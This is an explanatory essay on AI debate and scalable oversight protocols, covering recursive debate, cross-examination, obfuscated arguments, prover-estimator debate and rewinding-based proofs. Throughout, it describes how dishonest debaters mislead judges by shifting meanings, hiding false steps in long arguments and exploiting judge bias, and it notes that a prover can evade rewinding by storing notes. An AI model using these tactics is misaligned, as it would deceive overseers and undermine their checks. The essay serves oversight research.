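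*Debate is efficient with your time* puts the minimum a judge must inspect at roughly 20 bits for a million-bit question, however complex the problem. If the calculation has as many gates as the square of the question's length, the formula gives about 43 bits, which is still tiny. The larger difficulty in applying these figures to written arguments is that nearly all the bits are used to identify the gate, and checking the gate takes no effort. A person can read "step 500,000" in a second but may need much longer to check that step. The experts who graded olympiad solutions for *Hard2Verify* took about 16 minutes per step. The bounds also assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need as few queries.

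### Where two predictors of a tree disagree

Sometimes the two sides predict what people would conclude if they divided a question among themselves, instead of writing an argument. Beth Barnes, who led the 2019 experiments with Christiano and others, described a tree of such questions in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. In her example, a person choosing a holiday passes smaller questions to copies of themselves. One copy looks up fares, another the climate and another the travel restrictions, and each can pass on still smaller questions.

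In a simple version, a person who receives a question X either answers it or splits it in two. The first part, Y, goes to another person. The second part, Z, goes to a third person together with the answer to Y, and this person's answer is also the answer to X. Two models, P and Q, predict every answer in the tree, and the aim is to find a question on which one of them is wrong. The school trip gives a tree with three levels:

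| Level | Question | P predicts | Q predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What does the trip cost? | £1,800 | £1,850 |
| 2 | What do the buses cost? | £1,200 | £1,200 |
| 2 | If the buses cost £1,200, what does the trip cost? | £1,800 | £1,850 |
| 3, under the buses | How many people are going? | 130 | 140 |
| 3, under the buses | What do buses for that many people cost? | £1,200 | £1,200 |
| 3, under the rest | What do the tickets cost? | £600 | £650 |
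| 3, under the rest | What is £1,200 plus the cost of the tickets? | £1,800 | £1,850 |

The search starts at the top, where P and Q predict different answers. It first compares how they predict the person will split the question. If those splits differed, the search could stop there and a real person could be asked what to do. Here the splits match, and so do the predictions about the buses, so the predictions about the rest must differ. At level 2 the splits match again, but the predictions about the tickets differ. P and Q both predict that the next person will answer the ticket question directly, so the search has reached the bottom. A real person now sees that adults enter free and answers £600, which shows that Q was wrong.

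Each level takes about two comparisons, one for the split and one for the first part. A tree with 20 levels of splits has more than a million questions at the bottom, but the search would need only about 40 comparisons.

The search finds a disagreement only if it changes the answer at the root. P and Q also disagree about the number of people, but both numbers require three buses, so the search never examines that branch. If Q had got the tickets right, both predictors would have answered £1,800 and the search would not have started. A search for the first difference in the text would have stopped at the harmless headcount, while this one leads to the ticket price, which decides the answer. It therefore suits a judge who cares more about the conclusion than about finding every fault in a predictor.

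Each predictor's answers must also be consistent with one another. If Q predicts £1,850 for the whole trip but its predictions for the parts add up to £1,800, the search reaches a question that P and Q answer differently even though they give the same answers for both of its parts. This still exposes a mistake, because at least one predictor's answers are inconsistent.

### Stopping words from changing their meaning

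A server that has committed to a state with a hash cannot change it later, but debaters who write in ordinary language can change what they mean without changing their wording. Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem when they had people debate physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

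The researchers began with free discussion, which worked badly even when capable, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or answered with other questions. So the researchers made the debates recursive. Each debater supports a claim with two to four smaller ones, the other side objects to some of these, and the next round is only about one of the disputed objections. The winner of the last round wins the debate.

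The judge doesn't know which objections are real, so the debaters, who do know, have to choose which one to pursue. If choosing carried no penalty, a dishonest debater could keep steering the debate towards points that end in a draw. Barnes told Filan that the debater who chooses should receive a small penalty each time. An honest debater makes up for the penalties by reaching a clear error, while a dishonest one accumulates them without finding an error.

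Narrowing the dispute made ambiguity worse, because the judge saw each claim with little of its context. In one question, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but that doesn't show that any water spills. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement stays the same. The debater used the first meaning when the opponent disputed the increase and the second when the opponent disputed the conclusion.

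Cross-examination lets one debater question a copy of the other, saved when it made the disputed statement. The copy has no access to the later rounds, so it can't adapt its answer to them. This achieves much the same as making debaters write down all their claims in advance, as a server does when it commits to its whole history. Barnes considered requiring such a list, but a debater can't foresee every claim that an opponent's questions might call for.

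In the iceberg example, the honest debater would ask an earlier copy of the opponent whether the displacement includes the air. If the copy says the displacement covers only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says the air is included, the honest debater points out that the air escapes instead of sinking. A debater who answers at random will give different answers when asked several times, and the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater chooses to quote.

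Cross-examination also helps with the halving protocol when the state is too long for the judge to read. A debater then has to summarise the midpoint, and the summary may have one reading that fits the first half, another that fits the second, and none that fits both. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask about any detail of the full state and hold the other side to the answer. In complexity theory, cross-examination raises the limit of debate from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions would be far too long to write out.

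With language models, saving a copy is easy because a developer can remove the later messages and ask the question again. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a statement is true. A judge with two finished chains could do the same by giving each model only its text up to the disputed step and asking what a word there means.

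People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues had to approximate the rule. If an answer surprises the debater who asked for it, both debaters go back to the round in question, fix the answer and replay the debate from there. The group also suggested teams of two, in which a partner who has not heard the later rounds answers the same question, but had not tested this.

Cross-examination looked promising in several practical examples, but this is much weaker evidence than a measured success rate. A debater may still be able to evade it by never saying anything specific enough to attack. Training could also be unstable, because a dishonest debater has to stay consistent with its own copies while being unpredictable to its opponent, which is the same model.

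Irving and colleagues tested a simpler kind of commitment in an early experiment, where two programs argued about which digit an image showed by revealing six of its pixels to a judge. The honest program won 88.9% of the games when the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the dishonest one.

Barnes and colleagues also told their judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, so they could treat any claim both sides accepted as true. They argue that honesty is the best strategy if judges who make this assumption favour the honest side, even though the assumption is sometimes false. But they leave open how the assumption would affect training. If judges reward only complete honesty, not partial improvements, a model may find honest strategies hard to learn. The assumption is also risky for a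 judge choosing between two existing chains, since both may contain the same error.

### When the challenger has to guess

In all these protocols the honest challenger knows which part is false. But sometimes a debater knows that a conclusion is wrong and can't locate the flaw, so they have to pick a part at random. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) works out when guessing is good enough.

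Suppose a claim counts as justified if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. The defender says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is unjustified, no more than half do, so the defender is wrong about at least one-sixth of all the papers. These are among the two-thirds, so a challenger who picks one of those at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one the defender is wrong about. A few repetitions of the debate are then likely to expose the defender.

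If the defender says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one false paper is enough to overturn the majority, and checking one of the 50 at random might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The protocol therefore lets the challenger either pick a part to examine next or show that the argument is too sensitive to errors in single parts, in which case the defender loses.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 in the first example. If an argument has d levels and ρ is the same at each, the challenger finds a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so a few hundred repetitions would almost certainly find one. If each claim had 99 parts, an exhaustive search of the bottom level would mean checking 970,299 claims. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes an earlier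 protocol for the same class of problems, but that protocol guarantees the right result only on average over many questions, while the newer one guarantees it for each question.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. This limit is a problem for proofs and other derivations in which every step is necessary. A single false step breaks a 100-step argument of this kind, so ρ is 100, and a challenger who picks a step at random has only a 1% chance of finding the error.

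## Arguments whose flaw neither side can point to

A dishonest debater can deliberately build a long argument that depends on every step and contains a false step that neither side can feasibly find. The honest debater may know or suspect that the argument is wrong, but can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). In their experiments with human debaters, the dishonest side could often build such an argument.

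### Knowing that a number has factors without finding them

Barnes and Christiano's example of the problem is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored when they wrote. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a test that shows the number isn't prime, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but if the honest debater could always tell which, they could factor RSA-2048 by trying one X after another.

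Someone can know that a number has factors without finding them, and 91 is a small example. For any odd prime p, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 can't be prime, but the calculation doesn't show that 91 is 7 × 13. The Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable version of this idea, is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a comparably fast way to find their factors.

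*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* turns this into a recursive debate. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent disputes one range, and the debater divides that range again and repeats the claim. The opponent has to guess each time, so the debate almost always ends in a range that contains no factor, and the judge finds nothing wrong.

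Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake in a proof is good evidence that there isn't one, while failing to find a factor is weak evidence that none exists. Barnes returned to the contrast in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). Debaters who know mathematics can quickly tell whether a lemma in the proof is right, so they would know which part to challenge if the proof were wrong, but they have no similar way to narrow the search for a factor. She would like a protocol that distinguishes these two situations.

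### When a vague objection is fair

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and exactly one is wrong. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 10% chance of finding it. In the other 90% of cases the judge sees 100 correct steps, just as in an honest argument. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to have one flaw or none, seeing 100 correct steps lowers the probability of a flaw only from 50% to 47%. The judge would have to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw.

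An objection can be fair even if it doesn't name a step. If an argument has 1,000 steps and each has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A debater can therefore be almost certain of each step and still have good reason to reject the conclusion. But a dishonest debater can make the same objection to an argument with no mistakes.

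Following the argument down to one step doesn't show which debater is being honest, because the debaters hardly disagree about any single step. Barnes and Christiano laid out parts of two honest arguments about physics questions. Each part had around 30 claims and covered less than half of the full argument. The biggest disagreement at the end of any branch was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side there, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

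### How a debater builds an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. To defend an answer, the debater looks for a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim has to be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then defends that claim in the same way and repeats the process. Eventually the debater either reaches a true claim, which is easy to defend, or has collected enough false ones to make the answer look well supported. In her 2025 comment, Barnes said this method might not work for every claim, depending on what the debaters know.

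An honest debater may struggle to find the flaw even when the subject is familiar. Experts often know an answer from experience, using concepts that a layperson lacks. To convince a layperson, they have to work through a much longer argument, different from the reasoning that led them to the answer, and their instincts may not help them much in finding a mistake in it.

The debaters usually can't avoid the problem by writing out every step, as doubly-efficient debate requires. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that solves a problem with shortcuts it learned in training, each of which would take many more steps to justify to a person. If the model uses 1,000 shortcuts and each takes 1,000 steps to justify, the full argument has a million steps. In a recursive debate, the model would write out the 1,000 shortcuts and justify only the disputed one, for a total of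 2,000 steps. But if the challenger can't tell which shortcut is wrong, it has to ask for all the justifications, which again takes a million steps.

The same post suggests letting the challenger test whether its opponent can solve this kind of subproblem by posing similar problems whose answers the challenger already knows. In the factoring debate, the challenger could multiply two large primes and ask its opponent to factor the product. An opponent who can't do this has no good grounds for claiming that a range contains no factors. According to the post, the idea works in some cases and fails in others.

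Barnes and Christiano drew a more pessimistic conclusion. They had hoped that debate could support any answer that has a human-readable argument, however long. They now thought that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough for a debater to check in full, or robust enough to fail only if many steps are wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

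*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* builds on the second of these possibilities, robust arguments, and gives the challenger an easier task. The challenger, now called the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw and only says how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The defender, called the prover, then has to show that one of these estimates is wrong. The debate goes as follows:

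1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator says how likely the claim is to be true.
2. The prover says whether this estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few parts.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the parts, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A program works out how likely these probabilities make the whole claim and compares the result with the earlier estimate. If the earlier estimate was off in the direction the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the error. If it was off in the other direction, the prover loses.
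5. The prover picks one part, which becomes the claim for the next round.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the chosen part is true, and the program scores the estimate against this ruling in the same way.

The prover and the estimator play a zero-sum game in which each stage counts ρ times as much as the one before. As in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts.

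Suppose the claim is that a drug works, and both sides accept that this is true exactly when at least two of three trials are sound. The judge has time to check only one trial. With ρ = 2 and a single split, the opening answer has weight 0.25, the comparison between the whole and its parts has weight 0.5, and the judge's check has weight 1. The table shows the prover's average gain in four cases. In the first three, all the trials are sound and the prover is honest. In the last, the prover claims that the drug works although only one trial is sound, and neither side knows which.

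| Source of the prover's gain | Estimator is accurate | Estimator says 40% for the claim, 90% for each trial | Estimator says 40% for the claim, 60% for each trial | Prover lies, estimator says 0% for the claim, 33% for each trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening answer | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Whole compared with parts | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge's check | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0 |

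An estimator that wrongly doubts the drug loses more than an accurate one. If it gives the claim a 40% chance of being true but each trial an independent 90% chance of being sound, the trials imply 97.2% for the claim. The prover has said that 40% is too low, so it gains 0.5 × (0.972 − 0.4), or 0.29. The estimator can avoid this contradiction by giving a 40% chance that all three trials are sound and a 60% chance that only one is. Each trial then has a 60% chance of being sound, which is consistent with 40% for the claim, but the judge finds the chosen trial sound, so the prover gains 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

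In the last case, the estimator knows that only one trial is sound, so it gives each a one-in-three chance. These estimates are consistent with each other, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison. The prover can also pick a trial and say that its estimate is too low. One time in three the trial is sound and the prover gains 2/3, and two times in three it isn't and the prover loses 1/3, so the average gain is zero. The estimator therefore makes lying unprofitable without knowing which trials are unsound. A prover who told the truth about the drug would have gained 0.25 from the same estimator.

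The estimator can treat the 1,000-step argument in the same way. Suppose the prover splits it into ten parts, splits one of those into ten, and does this once more to reach a single step. The estimator rates the whole argument as wrong, but gives each of the first ten parts a 10% chance of containing the flaw, each of the next ten a 1% chance, and each single step a 0.1% chance. The judge will almost certainly find the last step correct, but the estimator had already given that a 99.9% probability, so the prover gains almost nothing.

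### Which arguments are stable

An honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is stable. Suppose each part of the argument has a probability of at most ε of getting the wrong answer, and the errors may be related in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

P(wrong conclusion) ≤ ρ × ε.

This must hold for every split that the debate might reach.

Suppose three sound trials each have a 10% chance of being judged wrongly. If the conclusion needs only two of them to be judged correctly, it is wrong 15% of the time in the worst case, where errors always come in pairs, so ρ is 1.5. If it needs all three, it is wrong 30% of the time in the worst case, where no two errors coincide, so ρ is 3. In the example above, ρ has to be 2 because the protocol must also work when only one or two trials are sound, and a single error can then change the majority.

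If the argument has d levels of splits, an honest prover gains at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, which is 0.25 in the example. Training takes on the order of ρ^d debates to start distinguishing honest provers from dishonest ones. With three levels and ρ = 2, that is about 8 debates. If every claim needs all of its ten parts, as in a mathematical proof, ρ is 10 and the same three levels take about 1,000 debates, which is no better than letting a challenger pick parts at random.

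Instability hurts only honest provers. A dishonest prover can't expect to gain from an unstable argument, because the estimator can assign its claims low probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong. In the paper's example of code review, a reviewer who can't find the bug in a long piece of code can still say that the code probably doesn't work. The programmer then has to supply enough tests to make the code credible, even if no single test is convincing.

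The original version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error. The original definition limited changes in the probability of each part given the answers to earlier parts, while the corrected one limits changes in the overall probability of each part. The July 2026 version credits Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun with finding and fixing the error.

An honest writer can make an argument more stable by adding independent evidence. For the original version, Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that a stable argument exists whenever the claims at the bottom have enough independent support. The method is a majority vote, as in the drug example. They acknowledge that a judge may not be able to tell whether evidence is independent. Three articles that confirm a result count as one piece of evidence if they all analyse the same data.

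A mathematical proof can't be replaced by a vote, so *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters write mathematical claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for less exact claims. This would work only if the important questions can be divided this neatly, which the paper describes as an optimistic hope.

### What the guarantee leaves open

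The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but it doesn't provide a way to train one. The proof starts with an estimator that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers, then adjusts the estimates whenever the prover could tell them from the truth. Only a limited number of adjustments are needed. But each one uses the true answers, which nobody has, so a developer can't run the procedure and would have to find a similar estimator through training in some other way.

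The computation the estimator needs also grows by a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 512 for three parts and more than a billion for ten, so the prover has to split claims into very few parts at a time. An honest prover must also be able to answer every smaller question that comes up, so the protocol doesn't work for a model that knows an answer but can't justify it in pieces.

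In the comments on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the mathematics but said it shouldn't change anyone's view much of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post. She had always known that a judge could avoid false conclusions by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but that rule would also reject honest arguments that are long and depend on every step. She allowed that the honest debaters in her experiments might have chosen the wrong tactics, and could have used more independent lines of evidence.

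Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if the prover can locate the flaw and the estimator can't. The prover could then steer the debate away from the flaw and benefit from the estimator's uncertainty about the sound parts. Irving replied that the two are supposed to have the same abilities, for instance because they are copies of one model, and that the estimator could also have access to the prover's reasoning. He agreed that the guarantee fails if the prover is a stronger or very different model.

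Charlie Steiner suggested that judges might have a systematic bias, such as rating gloomy claims as less likely than they are. If the estimator predicts the judge's biased answers, its probabilities may be inconsistent, and if it gives consistent probabilities, it disagrees with the judge. The prover can exploit either problem by choosing claims that trigger the bias. Irving considers this a big problem that needs more work, because a biased judge would reach wrong answers even with time to check every part of the argument.

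### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover and the estimator in debates about multiple-choice questions on long passages of text. Two commercial models replaced the human judge. The main experiment used a model with 1 billion weights in both roles. Training updated the estimator after every batch of debates, to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts, and updated the prover after every fifth batch.

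Neither side learned reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion weights did no better, although training the largest took four days. In one debate that Guan and Hou reproduce, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave each one a probability of about 50%.

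Guan and Hou argue that the failure is not merely a matter of scale, because rewards that favour honesty in theory don't necessarily teach a model to be honest. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of scale from the effect of the rewards. Even the largest model was small by 2026 standards, and if a prover can't split a claim into relevant parts, the experiment doesn't test the theory. Guan and Hou list model size and shallow debates among the likely causes, and say that the results don't refute the protocol. They also didn't plant hidden flaws or measure obfuscation, so the study shows how hard the protocol is to train but not whether a trained estimator could handle an obfuscated argument.

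A better test would need capable models and questions where debaters are tempted to obfuscate. Jacob Pfau suggested such a test in the comments on the 2025 post. The debaters see a textbook's proof of theorem X and argue over whether it uses theorem Y, while the judge can't see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural.

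### One prover and a random sample

Debate needs an honest opponent, which may not be available. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) instead uses a single prover that the judge doesn't have to trust. Its doubly-efficient interactive proofs limit the work of both the prover and the judge, as doubly-efficient debate does. They apply to calculations that include queries to an outside source, such as a person or a database.

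The protocols work for calculations that are robust. A calculation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the outside answers are wrong. One version works as follows:

1. The prover carries out the whole calculation and records every outside question with its answer. It commits to this record by sending the judge the root of a hash tree.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that the result follows from the recorded answers.
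3. The judge picks 2/ε of the recorded answers at random, has the prover reveal them, and checks them with the person or database.

For ε = 1%, the judge checks 200 answers, whether there are ten thousand in total or ten million, and nobody has to know where the wrong ones are. If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is at most 0.99^200, or about 13%, and repeating the check makes it much smaller. If 1% or fewer are wrong, they can't change the result.

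The requirement applies only to the outside answers. The steps between them can be as fragile as those of a mathematical proof, because the cryptographic proof covers every step. An argument with a million exact calculations and some human judgements could therefore qualify if its conclusion would still hold with a few of those judgements wrong.

The protocol is useless if the conclusion depends on every one of 1,000 human judgements, because ε then has to be below 0.001 and the judge would have to make more than 2,000 checks, more than twice the number of judgements. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol of this kind works for all calculations with outside answers. They suggest making a task robust through redundancy, for example by putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer. They also argue that a result which depends on every human answer isn't very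 meaningful, because people make mistakes.

They also give a protocol that needs only one outside check and doesn't require robustness, but the outside answers must follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so comparing them at one random point almost always reveals a difference. Anyone with a database can extend it to such a polynomial and compute its value at any point. This doesn't work when a person supplies the outside answers, because most of the points don't correspond to any meaningful question.

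### Rewinding the prover

The cryptographic proof takes the prover a lot of extra work and relies on unproven assumptions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a developer's ability to save a model's state and restore it later. The prover computes an encoded record of the whole calculation but doesn't send it. The judge then saves the prover's state, asks for one small piece of the record, restores the saved state and asks for another piece. As with the saved copies in cross-examination, the prover can't adapt its answers to the judge's other questions.

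The encoding is an error-correcting code, so changing even one entry of the original record changes a large share of the encoded version. By asking a few random questions, the judge can then check that the record is consistent and detect a false step without knowing where to look. The judge also checks a random sample of the outside answers, as in the protocol by Chen and colleagues, so the calculation again has to be robust. The number of outside checks is proportional to 1/ε and doesn't grow with the length of the calculation.

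The guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but not against one that can store notes somewhere the judge doesn't restore. A model with access to the internet or a shared file could leave itself a record of earlier questions.

Guan and colleagues tested how much work the method requires, using images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. A simple classifier guesses the digit from six pixels. The calculation runs the classifier on many different sets of six pixels from the same image and checks whether most of the guesses match a proposed digit. They varied the number of guesses from 256 to about 67 million, using 50 images. The judge had to check only about 76 guesses, however many there were in total, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result.

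With 67 million guesses, the judge took 12% of the time needed to run the calculation directly, not counting one-time preparation. The judge saved time only above about 7 million guesses. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct calculation. In a separate test on an ordinary calculation with no outside answers, the prover was about twice as fast with rewinding as with a leading cryptographic system.

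These results show that the method runs and that the number of checks can stay constant as the calculation grows. It stayed constant here because the task is a majority vote that was about equally robust at every size. The judge could have estimated such a vote without a prover, by running the classifier on a modest random sample of the pixel sets. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method would work on a task that needs the prover, or how many written arguments are robust enough for it.

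Both single-prover methods also require a complete description of the calculation, with every outside question marked. A judge comparing two essays or plans has no such description. Chen and colleagues leave open whether anything similar could work for tasks that people don't know how to do.

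## Disagreement spread over many small judgements

Two sides can reach very different conclusions even if neither argument contains a false step, because they weigh many pieces of evidence slightly differently and the differences add up. A judge who checks one disputed step then learns very little about whether either conclusion is right.

### How small differences add up

Suppose two experts are deciding whether a famous artist painted an unsigned portrait. Both start at 50% and consider the same 20 pieces of evidence, such as the brushwork, the pigments and a gap in the ownership records. It is easiest to follow their reasoning in log-odds. For a probability p,

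log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The weight of a piece of evidence is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely that evidence is if the artist painted the portrait than if someone else did. If the pieces are independent, their weights simply add up.

Expert A gives each of the 20 items a weight of 0.1, and expert B gives each a weight of −0.1. The weights differ by only 0.2, so after one item A is at 52.5% and B at 47.5%. After all 20, A's total is 2 and B's is −2, which puts A at 88% and B at 12%.

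Now suppose a judge settles some of the items entirely in A's favour, and B accepts the rulings:

| Items settled | B's probability | A's probability | Remaining gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 88% | 4.0 |
| 1 | 14% | 88% | 3.8 |
| 5 | 27% | 88% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 50% | 88% | 2.0 |
| 20 | 88% | 88% | 0 |

Each ruling closes a twentieth of the gap. If the experts had agreed on 19 items and differed by 4 on the last, one ruling would have closed the whole gap. They would probably have noticed that item themselves, because a difference of 4 means one expert considers the evidence about 55 times as favourable as the other does.

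Halving search gives an arbitrary result here. The experts' running totals move apart steadily, so the search ends wherever the gap becomes large enough to count as a disagreement. It ends at item 1 if any difference counts, at item 5 if the gap has to reach 20 percentage points, and at item 11 if it has to reach 50. Listing the evidence in a different order would put different items in those positions.

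### Where the differences come from

The portrait experts put different weights on the same evidence. Their steps match one to one, so a program can list the differences and show which are largest. But it won't find a mistake, because a reasonable expert could defend each weight.

Different starting assumptions can produce the same gap even if both experts weigh the evidence the same way. If A starts at 88% and B at 12%, and both think the 20 items cancel out, they end where they began. The judge can locate this disagreement by asking what each expert believed before seeing the evidence.

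An assumption that affects every step is harder to locate. An expert who expects a forgery may find the gap in the ownership records suspicious, while another assumes that someone lost the papers. Definitions can have the same effect. If A counts paintings by the artist's assistants as the artist's own work and B doesn't, they will read most of the evidence about brushwork differently. The judge can still identify the definition and have both experts reassess the evidence using the same one. Koçak and colleagues sort the premises in arguments about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral, and a judge could use these categories to look for a shared source of many small differences.

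Careful, honest people can also continue to disagree because they started from different assumptions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem about ideally rational people who start with the same probabilities. If their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge among them, those probabilities must be equal. But the paper calls the assumption of identical starting probabilities problematic, so the theorem doesn't show that one side in a real dispute must have reasoned badly.

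Sometimes the two sides use different frameworks and have no steps to align. One expert might trace the portrait through letters and sale catalogues, while the other compares it with the artist's known works. The judge can then identify only the choice of method as the point where they diverge, and look for a new test where the two methods lead to different predictions, such as whether an X-ray will show a sketch beneath the paint.

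### Settling a claim to learn whom to trust

Paul Christiano, who worked with Barnes on the debate experiments, argues in *Argument, intuition, and recursion* (2018) that two people may disagree about too many smaller questions to settle a significant fraction of them. He suggests that they can still settle a few and use the results to correct the intuitions behind the rest.

In Christiano's view, intuitions can be quick approximations of long arguments. An economist who has worked through many simple models can guess how a steel tariff would affect employment without doing the calculation. If a more detailed argument then contradicts the guess, the economist should correct the intuition as well as the answer. Christiano thinks 99% of the benefit comes from correcting the intuition, because the same intuition affects many other questions.

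His procedure involves two people who disagree, Alice and Bob, and an observer, Judy:

1. Alice explains her answer in terms of simpler questions.
2. Where Bob disagrees, they make sure they mean the same thing, exchange brief arguments and take each other's opinion into account.
3. They choose the most significant disagreement that remains and repeat the process with it.
4. They stop when they no longer disagree significantly about any smaller claim, which may be because the claim is simple enough for Judy to judge.
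5. At least one of them learns that they were wrong. Both adjust their intuitions, including how much they trust each other, and start again from the original question.

Christiano's procedure works down to a simple claim much as a recursive debate does, but it uses the result differently. In the school trip example, settling the ticket price settles the total, because the total depends on it. Each claim settled in Christiano's procedure is instead evidence about whose judgement to trust on all the others.

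This can make one ruling close much more than a twentieth of the gap. Suppose eight of the 20 items about the portrait concern brushwork, and settling one of them shows that A habitually overrates this artist's typical strokes. If A adopts B's weight for all eight, A's total falls from 2 to 0.4, a probability of 60%, and 40% of the gap disappears. But if the 20 differences are unrelated, settling one doesn't help settle the rest.

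Christiano describes two ways the disagreement could end. Alice and Bob may gradually absorb each other's intuitions, which could take as long as it took to develop them. Or they may learn to respect each other's opinions, because if they keep disagreeing, the average of their views will do better than at least one of them. Suppose Alice gives each of ten claims an 80% chance that Judy will accept it, and Bob gives each 20%. If Judy accepts five, the average forecast of 50% has a mean squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.34 for both Alice and Bob. If she accepts eight, Alice does best with an error of 0.16, but the average forecast's 0.25 is still better than Bob's 0.52. If Bob refuses to learn from this, Judy can give his opinion less weight.

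The procedure has several limits, most of which Christiano acknowledges. Alice and Bob are predicting what Judy will believe after hearing the arguments, so at best they learn what follows from her beliefs and standards of evidence. The procedure can't resolve a suspicion by Alice that Bob is reporting evidence selectively. It also generally fails if small disagreements about intermediate claims grow into large ones later, as they can in a proof. Christiano says that his account of intuition describes partly how he reasons and partly how he thinks people should reason, and that he can't give much empirical evidence that the approach works.

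### Looking for a crux

A crux is a claim that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Searching for one makes sense if a single claim accounts for much of the disagreement. None of the 20 items about the portrait is a crux, because A could adopt B's weight for any single item and still be at 86%. But new evidence, such as a dated receipt from the artist's studio, could be a crux because it might convince both experts.

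Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), looked for cruxes in a real dispute between two sides whose views were very far apart. They ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

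The 22 participants formed two groups of 11. The sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) and two domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They wrote to one another on a forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each person had to summarise the other's views.

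The groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to new attention from policymakers and the public, not to the discussions. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the remaining gap.

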